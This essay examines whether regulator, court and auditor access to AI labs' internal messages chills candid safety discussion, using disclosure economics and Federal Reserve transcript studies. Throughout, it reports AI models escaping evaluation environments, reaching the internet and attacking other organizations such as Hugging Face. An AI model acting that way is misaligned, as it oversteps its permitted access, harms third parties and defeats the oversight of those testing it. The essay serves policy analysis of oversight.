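# Does regulator access to internal messages chill candid safety discussion inside AI labs?

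## Who can read a lab's internal messages, and what a chilling effect would be

People who work on the safety of advanced AI do much of their thinking in chat channels, email threads, shared documents and code comments. These records belong to the companies that develop the most capable AI models (labs, for short), and outsiders increasingly obtain them. An overseer is a regulator, court, legislature or outside auditor with authority or permission to examine a lab. Access lets overseers learn what a lab knew about its models, and when, but it may also change what the lab's staff write. A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from legitimate speech because they fear the consequences of someone reading it. The question is whether overseers' access chills frank safety discussion inside labs, and by how much.

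Suppose a researcher is testing an unreleased model and notices that it tried to reach a server outside its test environment in three of two hundred runs. A misconfigured tool could explain the logs. The researcher drafts a message for the team's channel: "I think it's trying to get out. We shouldn't ship until someone understands this." A colleague might resolve the question within an hour. But once sent, the message will stay on the company's servers, perhaps for years, and a lawyer who finds it after an accident will present it as proof that the company knew about the danger.

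The scenario resembles events of 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar testing incidents.

Most workplace posts of this kind are discoverable, meaning that an opponent in a lawsuit can compel the company to hand them over. The main exception is privilege, a legal rule that lets a company withhold certain communications from a court or an opponent. Attorney-client privilege, the best-known form, covers confidential exchanges made to get or give legal advice. It does not cover a worry posted to forty engineers, and copying in a lawyer does not change that. The privilege also does not extend to the underlying facts, so a memo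 to counsel about the strange test runs may be privileged while the test logs remain discoverable.

A chilling effect would damage an organization's safety-reporting culture. In such a culture, people share the habit of reporting hazards, mistakes and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) early and plainly, even when they are their own. The habit lasts only while people expect reports to lead to fixes rather than punishment.

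### How the message gets out

Outsiders can read the researcher's post through six main routes, which differ a good deal in how much ordinary conversation they reach.

| Route | Who reads | What triggers it | Does it reach everyday messages? | Can the material become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand | Agency lawyers and investigators | An agency opens an investigation | Yes, within the subject of the demand | Usually only if the agency goes to court |
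| Discovery | Opposing lawyers, their experts, the judge | Someone sues | Yes, if relevant and not privileged | Yes, through court filings and trial |
| Legislative subpoena | Committee members and staff | A committee opens an inquiry | Yes | Yes, if the committee chooses |
| Statutory document request | The regulator's staff | A regulator checks compliance | Seldom; mostly formal documents and written answers | Rarely, since officials owe confidentiality |
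| Voluntary audit | The auditor, then the company's board | The company agrees | Only as far as the company allows | Only if someone chooses to publish |
| Leak | Reporters, then anyone | An insider's decision or a security flaw | Yes | Yes, at once |

A civil investigative demand is a US agency's compulsory request for documents or testimony before any lawsuit. The agency can send one without a judge's approval but must go to court if the company refuses. In the summer of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an investigation of AI companies, and on October 14 it sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. According to one person familiar with the matter, cited in *The FTC demanded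 documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices and privacy policies.

It is unclear from that description whether the demands name chat logs or email, but they probably cover both anyway. The statute that gives the FTC this power defines documentary material broadly enough to include communications and electronic files, so a demand for documents about a security incident would cover an engineer's post about it. Federal law keeps what the agency collects confidential, with large exceptions. The FTC can share the material with congressional committees and other law enforcement agencies, and can use it in court.

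The investigation has since expanded beyond documents. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), and a spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too. This matters because executives under oath have to answer questions about conversations that left no record, such as a talk in a corridor, although memory is vaguer than a log and easier to misrepresent.

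The FTC is also looking at outside evaluators. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, named METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, as a subject of the investigation, and Curi's source expected demands to go to third-party AI organizations later. A lab researcher who messages an evaluator about a worry leaves a second copy on a server that the lab's lawyers don't control.

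In discovery, each side in a lawsuit can force the other to hand over evidence. In US federal courts it covers any matter that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportionate to the needs of the case; state courts apply broadly similar rules. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its demands. The states allege that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Staff messages about how the chatbot treats teenagers are clearly relevant to that claim, but the post about the three odd test runs might not be. A judge can order the parties to keep exchanged material confidential, but documents that either side files or shows at trial usually become public. Once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit,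 it must preserve relevant messages, so a lab facing this much litigation cannot simply set its chat to delete automatically.

Legislative subpoenas face the fewest limits. A congressional committee needs a legislative purpose, which it can usually show, and it may publish what it obtains. Congress has also long maintained that it need not honor attorney-client privilege, so even a memo to counsel may not stay private.

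### Europe's requests for documents

The European Union instead built its access around documents that companies must produce by law. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. 高 (2026) lists the powers by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission's AI Office can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

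The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A Spanish technology blog, TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a figure that deserves some caution. When asked in September about OpenAI's runaway agents, a Commission spokesperson described the Act as "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

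Article 91 covers the documentation that the Act obliges providers to keep, plus any additional information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The second category is broad enough to include the internal messages around a particular incident. But the Commission usually asks for technical documentation, risk assessments and written answers, which a company's staff write knowing that a regulator will read them. The unit that evaluates models also had only 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), too few to read the chat history of even one large lab.

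The European rules can still affect everyday messages indirectly, because the Act penalizes incorrect or misleading answers to regulators. If a lab rates a danger as low in its formal risk assessment while many messages in the team's channel express alarm, those messages become evidence against the assessment. A cautious lawyer could respond by making the assessment franker or by encouraging the team to write less in the channel.

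### Auditors, reporters and intruders

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which adds readers with the companies' consent. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) According to Mascellino, companies should run internal controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. Trump called the pact "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duty. On December 3 the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but they set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House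 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Those published commitments don't entitle an auditor to read staff messages. An auditor can assess a control from policies, test results and system logs, and the company that pays the auditor also negotiates what the auditor sees. Interviews and a sample of real incident threads would better show whether staff trust the controls, but access to them depends on the contract. The Accord is therefore a weak source of chill for now. Its reports go to a board committee, and a worried engineer has more reason to fear a plaintiff's lawyer than a director. But a court or agency can demand the audit report, as it can other company documents.

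Leaks can expose internal messages without any formal procedure. In September 2026 The New York Times described emails in which two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. The Straits Times carried the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months after the warnings, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with other organizations. No court or agency is known to have seen the emails before reporters did.

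Independent security researchers had also found flaws that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the same reporting. Limits on what regulators may read would not have protected those messages.

Disclosure by one route also tends to lead to disclosure by another. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that if anyone sues OpenAI over its agents, the Times headline will be "Exhibit One". He compared the affair to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for fuel-tank fires in rear-end collisions. The exhibit would be the emails rather than the headline, but the sequence is realistic. Plaintiffs learn from a leak what to request, obtain it in discovery, and make it public at trial. This makes it hard to reassure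 staff by restricting any single overseer. A researcher deciding whether to post a message cannot know who will eventually read it, and may well write for the most hostile reader.

### Four responses

The researcher who expects such a reader can respond in four ways, which people often lump together as "chilling" although they do different damage.

The simplest response is to say less. An employee with a worry doesn't post it, so neither colleagues nor overseers learn of it. This is the response most people have in mind, and in principle it is the easiest to measure, because the number of posts falls.

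A researcher may still post a concern but word it guardedly, so that "I think it's trying to get out" becomes "Observed some unexpected network calls in testing; may merit follow-up." The guarded version is accurate, but a busy colleague will scroll past it, and an investigator two years later may conclude that nobody was alarmed. A count of messages would miss this change. Guarded wording is also the hardest response to judge, because the original message was a guess, and replacing a guess with an observation in one sense makes a better report. But the new message omits the researcher's sense of how bad things might be, which is often what a manager most needs.

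A third possibility is that staff give the warning off the record, by speaking in person, using a personal device or deleting the messages afterward. Teammates who are included still get the full warning, but neither overseers nor the company have a record of it. A new colleague who later encounters the same behavior will find nothing when searching the channel. Deleting messages that the company has a duty to preserve is also unlawful, while ordinary silence is not.

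The last response is not investigating. The researcher leaves the three odd runs alone, or a manager declines to pay for two thousand more that would show whether the pattern is real. No one is hiding anything, because no one knows whether there is a problem. This is the worst outcome for safety and the least visible, since a test that someone decided not to run looks the same as one that nobody thought of. The law gives companies some incentive to stay ignorant, because liability often depends on what a company knew. That incentive is limited, because liability frequently also depends on what the company should have known.

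These behaviors can have causes other than outside access. People also keep quiet because they fear their manager, dislike conflict or doubt that anyone will act. The reply that the two OpenAI employees received would discourage plenty of colleagues even if no regulator could read their messages. Silence at a lab is therefore not enough to show that overseers caused it.

### What access is for

Any loss of candor has to be weighed against what overseers learn from reading internal messages. Outsiders already knew that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environments, but the Times story revealed that two employees had warned of poor monitoring months earlier and that executives had answered with a release schedule. Those details change the remedy, because more research and better tests would be the sensible response if nobody at the company had seen the danger. If people saw it and were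 overruled, more research would not have helped, and the company needed somebody with the power to stop a release.

Without access, overseers depend on what a company chooses to announce. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

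The OpenAI emails are difficult for either side of the dispute to use as evidence. Two employees wrote down a serious warning and sent it to the leadership of a company that lawyers were already watching, so the prospect of outside readers did not silence everyone. But a colleague who had the same worry and decided not to write it down would have left nothing for a reporter to find.

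## How the expectation of being read changes what people say

That colleague's decision can be written as a calculation with only a few parts. The sketch below uses invented numbers, because nobody has measured the real ones at a lab. It helps show which quantities matter and how changing each one would affect the decision.

### Writing, speaking or keeping quiet

Suppose a researcher has a concern, and seeing someone act on it is worth v to them. If they write it in the team's channel, someone acts on it with probability a_W. If they only say it aloud, the probability is a_S, which is lower because speech reaches fewer people and they forget it. Writing also carries a risk. With probability p, someone later uses the message against its author, who loses L through, say, a hostile deposition or a stalled career. Writing beats speaking when

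(a_W − a_S)v > pL

Let v = 10, a_W = 0.5, a_S = 0.3 and L = 50. Writing rather than speaking then adds (0.5 − 0.3) × 10 = 2 to the expected value of raising the concern, and people stop writing once p, the chance of trouble, passes 2/50, or 0.04. Halving L to 25 raises that threshold to 0.08. Someone who stops writing still raises the concern aloud, but its chance of getting attention falls from 50 percent to 30 percent.

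In this model, p is the chance that someone uses the message against its writer, not the chance that someone reads it. An overseer could read everything without raising p if a credible rule, called a use limit, restricted what the overseer could do with the material. Conversely, writers act on their own estimate of p, and one famous trial exhibit could raise that estimate across a whole industry even if the true risk stayed tiny.

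The same arithmetic applies to guarded wording. Suppose a cautious version of the message has a 0.4 probability of prompting action, and its author loses only 10 if it surfaces. The plain message is then worth 5 − 50p, the guarded one 4 − 10p and speech 3. People write plainly while p is below 0.025, write guardedly between 0.025 and 0.1, and switch to speech above that. With these numbers, a lab would lose its plain warnings well before the number of messages fell. But if colleagues ignored guarded messages more often, few people would write them, and the switch to speech would come at a lower p.

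Fear of the employer complicates this. Let r be the cost of offending one's employer by raising the concern in any form, and set guarded wording aside. Speaking is now worth 3 − r and writing 5 − r − 50p. What outside access does depends on r:

- With r below 3, rising access moves people from writing to speech, as before.
- With r between 3 and 5, speech is no longer worthwhile, though writing still is if p is small. At r = 4 the researcher stops writing once p passes 0.02 and then says nothing at all.
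- With r above 5, the researcher stays silent even if no outsider could ever read the channel.

Once p passes 0.04, everyone with r above 3 is already silent, so further regulator access has no effect on them. Barring regulators from the channel would not get someone to speak again if r alone had silenced them. The main concern is the middle group, because a modest fear of the boss and a modest fear of outsiders together silence them completely.

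The weakest assumption here is probably that L is positive, meaning that a message hurts its writer when outsiders read it. After an accident, an engineer who wrote "we shouldn't ship" can prove they objected. The message damages the company, but it hurts the engineer mainly if the company or the public blames them for writing it. The emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring make the executives look worse than the employees. For someone who expects to need that kind of proof, L is negative, and outside access is a reason to write more. The effect of access therefore depends a good deal on whether employers make their own legal exposure a problem for staff, for instance by rebuking people who write alarming things.

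### What readers will think of the author

A message can also harm its author even if nobody uses it in a proceeding, because readers form an opinion of whoever wrote it. In its 1974 ruling on President Nixon's tapes, the US Supreme Court reasoned that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances." Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, quotes the passage as an informal version of a result in career-concerns theory, the branch of economics that studies people who act partly to influence what others believe about their ability.

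The theory first predicted a discipline effect, in which people prepare and behave better because they expect to be observed. In Bengt Holmström's model, which *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) applies to the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, observers cannot see ability directly and infer it from results. The more precise their evidence, the stronger the incentive to work hard. A researcher who expects outside readers might rerun a test and attach the logs before posting about it.

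The same model explains why economists usually expect newcomers to respond more. A veteran's reputation is mostly settled, so one more message barely changes it. Observers give a new piece of evidence the weight e/(h + e), where e is the precision of the evidence and h is how much they already know about the person. Effort depends on a discounted sum of such weights. Doubling e from 1 to 2 raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.67 for a newcomer with h = 1, but only from 0.09 to 0.17 for a veteran with h = 10.

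Prat showed how observation can also backfire through the conformity effect, in which people voice less dissent because they expect to be observed. His numerical example applies to the researcher with the odd test runs. Suppose the runs are equally likely to come from a tool fault or a real escape attempt, and half of all researchers are able. An able researcher always recognizes a tool fault but can only guess when the attempt is real. The others guess in both cases. Nobody knows who is able, including the researchers themselves.

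Under these assumptions, a researcher whose own reading points to an escape attempt is right two times in three and should say so. But suppose a reader expects honest reports, sees the message, and later learns the truth. If the cause was a tool fault, writing "tool fault" raises the reader's estimate that the researcher is able from 1/2 to 2/3, while writing "escape attempt" drops it to zero, because an able researcher never makes that mistake. If the attempt was real, the estimate stays at 1/2 whatever the researcher wrote. Writing "tool fault" is therefore always safer for the researcher's reputation. Researchers stop reporting honestly, and if they all write "tool fault" they are right only half the time. If the reader saw only whether each call was right, and not which call it was, researchers would follow their own judgment and be right five times in eight.

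Unlike ordinary fear of punishment, this pressure can push people toward alarm as well as reassurance, because they say whatever readers expect an able person to say. If able researchers stood out for spotting real escapes, the same pressure would produce many false alarms. The problem also disappears when the difference between the two answers is small enough. In the example, if able researchers recognized real attempts at least three-quarters of the time, researchers would still report honestly and reading the messages would only help.

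Prat also found that readers can see more of a decision without causing conformity when they are more likely to learn how it turned out, because someone who merely imitates an able person risks visible failure. He therefore expected organizations to keep deliberations closed until the consequences are known, and he pointed to Sweden, which releases working papers only after officials have implemented a decision. By that logic, a court reading messages after an accident should cause less conformity than an auditor reading about risks that may never materialize. Many worries inside an AI lab concern rare or future dangers, so it may be years before anyone can tell whether a dissenter was right.

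The prediction that people will conform also depends on their not knowing how skilled they are. Hansen and colleagues review models in which experts do know, and there the bias can reverse: experts take contrarian positions or exaggerate to look confident. A well-known safety researcher might therefore write alarming messages more often for an outside audience, which would distort discussion but not chill it. Evidence from finance fits conformity better, at least among beginners. Hong, Kubik and Solomon, whose work Hansen and colleagues cite, found that equity analysts with less than three years of forecasting experience deviated less from the consensus than more experienced analysts did.

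How much this applies to regulator access depends on whose opinion the researcher cares about. Managers and colleagues already read the channel, so most of the pressure to look clever exists without any overseer. Regulators and courts are additional outside readers, but they matter to a researcher's reputation only if they, or the journalists who follow them, can affect the researcher's next job.

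### Whether the company looks at all

A company decides whether to pay for a safety test before anyone can write a message about the result. Economists have studied this choice under disclosure duties, which require a company to reveal what it knows about the risks of its products. Regulator access to internal messages resembles a disclosure duty that is enforced inconsistently, since a bad result comes out only if a regulator asks for it.

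A seller with a bad test result can hide it by staying silent if some other sellers have not tested their products, because buyers can't tell it apart from them. But if buyers know that every seller has tested, and proving the result costs nothing, the safest seller will announce its result. The next safest then has the same reason to announce, and so on, until buyers can infer that a silent seller has the worst result. Economists call this unraveling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the strong assumptions it needs, including that every seller knows its own quality.

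Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) analyzes how disclosure rules affect product testing. To illustrate with invented figures, a company earns 12 if buyers learn its product is safe, 4 if they learn it is dangerous, and 7 if they know the company never tested it. Good and bad results are equally likely.

| | Expected profit if it tests | Profit if it doesn't | Value of testing |
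|---|---|---|---|
| Company must reveal results | (12 + 4)/2 = 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Company may stay silent | (12 + 6)/2 = 9 | 6 | 3 |

The 6 in the lower row is what a silent company earns when buyers suspect it of hiding something. If the test costs 2, the company runs it only if it can hide a bad result. The duty makes testing less valuable because the company can no longer hide bad news, and because buyers who trust the duty assume that a silent company doesn't know whether there is a problem.

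This is the formal version of the fear that researchers will not investigate odd test runs. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite described the same effect in 1985. Dranove and Jin illustrate it with a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results.

But Polinsky and Shavell found that society could be better off under either rule. Secrecy encourages extra tests, which bring more good news to buyers, but the bad news stays hidden. Using an earlier model, Shavell concluded in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) that voluntary disclosure leads to too much information gathering and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers.

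The 2010 model also differs greatly from an AI lab. When the model covers precautions at all, the firm chooses them before it learns the risk, so testing never helps it build a safer product. A lab tests largely to fix what it finds, which gives it a reason to investigate whatever the disclosure rule and should weaken the effect. The public also loses more from each test a lab skips than the model implies.

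Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modeled an agency that inspects a firm and fines it for concealing results. In their model, tougher monitoring reduced selective reporting but also discouraged the firm from searching for information, partly because the public becomes more confident when an inspection finds nothing. That confidence rewards a firm that never looked, and a clean audit could similarly reward a lab that never looked for safety problems. Even so, enforcing disclosure left society better off in most of the paper's examples.

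### When ignorance stops paying

Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that a disclosure duty cannot reduce testing if a regulator can fully control what companies test, but they note that real requirements are narrow. US rules, for example, made bicycle makers test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A regulator could likewise require a lab to run a standard set of evaluations. It would struggle to require the follow-up that matters most, the two thousand extra runs after three strange ones, because only the people who saw the three know there is anything to follow up.

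Liability can also change the result, depending on its form. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. Buyers expect compensation, so they don't need to know the risk, and in the model it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care, and Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory disclosure still discourages testing. But in their model, negligence means taking too little care in making the product. If courts also treated a failure to test as negligent, a manager who declined to fund the extra runs would be creating evidence against the company instead of avoiding it.

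A further condition is that outsiders cannot tell whether a company lacks information or is withholding it. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify that a firm has not tested. An overseer with access to a lab's test logs might see which experiments it ran and which it stopped after an odd result. If so, broader access would make it harder for the lab to avoid learning about problems. This is one of the better arguments for giving overseers technical records, even if they don't read internal messages.

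Writers on AI policy mostly agree that companies have an incentive to suppress evidence of danger, but they disagree about the remedy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers will suppress records of danger unless they have a duty to document risks, and that required documentation under outside scrutiny pushes them to be more diligent. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors, meaning liability protection for those who disclose, because without them companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. The two remedies can coexist, with safe harbors protecting the voluntary remarks that no rule could have demanded and documentation duties producing the records a company would rather not create.

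Competition gives labs a reason for secrecy even without an overseer. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can prove its AI has a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders prepare, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so it also suggests that the lab is ahead and may lead a rival to speed up. In the model, labs with more to lose from a rival speeding up withhold their evidence more often. The model covers public warnings, not staff messages, but managers with the same worry could well discourage frank writing that might leak.

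### Telling the explanations apart

Each of these accounts can explain a quiet channel, but they differ on whose behavior changes when outside access grows and on what would reverse that change.

| Explanation | What changes as outside access grows | Where the change is largest | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal risk of writing | Plain warnings give way to guarded ones and to speech | Topics likely to end in court | A use limit that staff believe |
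| Discipline effect | Messages become better prepared | Newcomers | No candor is lost |
| Conformity effect | Written dissent falls | Newcomers; risks with no visible outcome | Reading only after the outcome is known |
| Avoiding knowledge | Optional tests fall, and so does all talk about them | Tests likely to bring bad news | Required tests, or liability for not testing |
| Fear of the employer | Little, except among people already close to silence | Teams with hostile managers | A change of management |
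| Fear of rivals | Little, unless findings could leak | Leading labs | Confidential reporting |

Test logs would be especially informative. If odd results still lead to follow-up experiments after the channel goes quiet, people are probably discussing them elsewhere. If the experiments stop too, the company may have stopped looking for problems. A safer model would produce the same pattern, so the comparison has to use tests that gave similarly odd results before and after access changed.

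Seniority is a less reliable clue than the theory suggests. Newcomers have the most reputation to build, but they are also easier to fire, so finding them quieter than veterans at a single moment is weak evidence that being read is the cause. It would be much better evidence if the gap appeared when outsiders gained access, while the managers stayed the same. Even that gap could come from newcomers preparing more carefully as well as from conforming. To separate the two, researchers would need to check whether newcomers' messages contain more data and whether they still disagree with their seniors.

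## Central bankers and officials whose records are published

The US Federal Reserve nearly ran this comparison by accident in 1993. Its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), consists of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but only after typing a nearly verbatim transcript of each meeting, and they kept a copy in the archive.

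As Hansen and colleagues recount, the transcripts came to light because Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, pressed it to be more open. Most members learned of them on a conference call on October 15, 1993. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year lag. From that November, members assumed that outsiders would eventually read everything they said, although the committee did not formally extend the policy to future meetings until February 1995. The news surprised nearly everyone on the committee, and nobody had proposed publication as a way to improve bad meetings. Researchers can therefore compare how the same people made the same kind of decision, under the same chairman, before and after they learned that outsiders would read the transcripts.

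The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that members often tried out half-formed ideas and dropped them, and that if they had to worry about early publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements." He was defending his own committee's secrecy, so his prediction was hardly neutral, but researchers could test it.

### Fewer voiced objections

Meade and Stasavage ran the first test in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). Because formal votes on the committee are nearly unanimous, they looked at whether each member disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposal during the discussion at 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. They found that publication made members more reluctant to dissent. Their earlier working paper (2004) found this for dissent over both the interest rate and the "bias," the committee's signal of which way it might move next.

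The size of the change is easiest to see in raw counts from the same data. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) tabulates these for 32 meetings on each side of 1993.

| Voting members only | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on the chairman's proposal | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced dissents | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| Voiced dissents by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Voiced dissents by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
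| Formal votes against the chairman | 35 | 13 |
| Members who objected aloud but voted with the chairman | 27 | 16 |

Voiced dissent fell by almost half, but other things changed too. Swank and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that calmer economic conditions left the committee with less to argue about. It changed its rate ten times in the later period, compared with five in the earlier one, and departed more often from the bias it had previously signaled. The effect of new membership is harder to rule out, because President Clinton appointed several academic economists as governors, and dissent fell most among the governors.

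*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) provides similar evidence from a longer series, with 5,570 recommendations coded from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before publication, governors disagreed with the chair 29 percent of the time. Afterward, their rate of disagreement fell by about ten percentage points and the presidents' rate by about four.

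Fear of the chair probably explains much of the silence in both periods. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred rate change passes almost one for one into the final decision, that other members' preferences have little effect, and that public dissent appears to carry a penalty. But Greenspan chaired every meeting in the 1989–1997 data, so his dominance cannot explain the drop unless it grew at about the same time.

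### More numbers, fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues studied how members talked as well as whether they dissented. They followed the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, from four years before to four years after, and analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members take turns presenting a reading of the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. In the policy discussion, the chairman opens by stating the decision he wants and the others react, so they can prepare less and can more easily simply agree with him.

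The researchers counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also sorted the transcripts into 40 topics using a topic model, which is software that groups words that tend to occur together. They used the topics a member dwelt on to estimate how likely that member was to be voicing dissent.

In the policy discussion after 1993, the average member used 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer statements. Questions fell by 29 percent and the use of numbers rose by 45 percent. This closely resembles the stiff meeting Greenspan had feared. But editing may explain some of the change, because Fed staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, and removing short interjections would produce the same pattern.

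Their main test avoids this problem by comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, since editing and economic news should affect both groups. If concern for reputation drives the change, newcomers should respond more. The table shows how much more a newcomer's behavior changed than a colleague's with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before publication.

| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
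|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Share of time on data topics | +24% | No clear difference |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Choice of topics | Less like colleagues' | Narrower, and by one measure more like colleagues' |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not estimated | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, newcomers brought more data and raised subjects that their colleagues had not, as the discipline effect predicts. On the same day, once the chairman had stated a position, the same newcomers asked fewer questions, covered fewer topics and agreed more often, as the conformity effect predicts.

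The evidence on dissent is the weakest. The effect is about three percentage points, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40. They also applied the newcomer comparison to Meade and Stasavage's original measure and found no significant difference, although the estimate had the expected sign. The drop in questions and statements is much larger. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the news had broken in October 1990, they found almost no effect, so newcomers were probably not already drifting this way.

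To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence. They reasoned that if a member's remarks carry more information, other members should take up the same topics. They compared the topics each member raised in the economic discussion with those that other members covered in the policy discussion that followed. Being echoed by influential members counted for more, much as in Google's original method for ranking web pages. They then made the same comparison between one meeting's policy discussion and the next meeting's.

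Newcomers' influence relative to veterans rose by 2 to 7 percent within meetings and by 1 to 6 percent across meetings, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Their influence on the topics Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 percent. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect.

That conclusion needs some care, because the score tracks what colleagues talked about, not whether they learned anything true. A newcomer who guessed which subjects would interest Greenspan next would also score well. A member can also set the agenda with new regional figures while withholding the opinion that the committee is about to make a mistake. Hansen and colleagues say their result does not show that monetary policy improved.

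### Whether arguments and decisions got worse

Fewer objections don't necessarily mean poorer reasoning. In a 2017 study, the political scientists John Woolley and Joseph Gardner counted words that signal a reasoned argument, such as those that introduce a premise or a conclusion. After allowing for economic conditions and who was in the chair, they found that publication had no effect on how much members reasoned. Who was in the chair had a considerably larger effect, and members reasoned more when they disagreed more often and shared the talking time more equally.

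This finding is compatible with the others, because a member can read out a carefully argued speech in favor of whatever the chairman has just proposed. Word counts would include the "because" and the "therefore" but not the objection the member withheld. Woolley and Gardner also estimated an average effect over several decades instead of comparing newcomers with veterans, so they could have missed a change confined to newcomers.

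Iaryczower and colleagues also asked whether members' recommendations were right. In their model, the economy needs either tighter or looser policy. Each member has imperfect information about which it needs, a personal leaning toward one of the two, and some desire to look competent and unbiased. They estimated these quantities from the recommendations, then calculated how often members would have been right with and without publication. By their estimates, publication improved recommendations over the whole period, making them better in recessions but worse in booms.

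Their explanation is that governors leaned toward low rates and presidents toward high ones, and that members who expected the record to be read held these leanings back. If so, part of the dissent that disappeared was bias, and the committee was better off without it. This seriously challenges the view that a fall in dissent is a loss in itself. But nobody observes the right interest rate directly, so the conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, including that its two states of the economy fairly summarize what the committee had to judge.

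Laboratory experiments can avoid that difficulty because the experimenters choose the right answer. In an experiment that Hansen and colleagues cite as evidence of conformity, Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes gave committee members private clues of differing quality and an incentive to appear well informed. They varied whether outsiders could see only the committee's decision or its internal workings as well. Openness made committees pool their information less well, both when they talked and when they voted, and open committees' error rates differed sharply from those of secret ones. However, participants were more forthcoming in public than the theory predicted.

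The experiment's results probably differ from the Fed results because participants could not look for better clues than the ones they received, so being watched could distort what they shared without making them prepare. FOMC members had six or seven weeks to prepare between meetings. Openness therefore looks worst when people cannot improve what they know before they speak, as when a researcher reacts to a strange test result that came in an hour ago.

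### The meeting before the meeting

Transcripts record only what people say in the meeting. Swank and colleagues argue that publishing them leads members to hold their real debate elsewhere beforehand.

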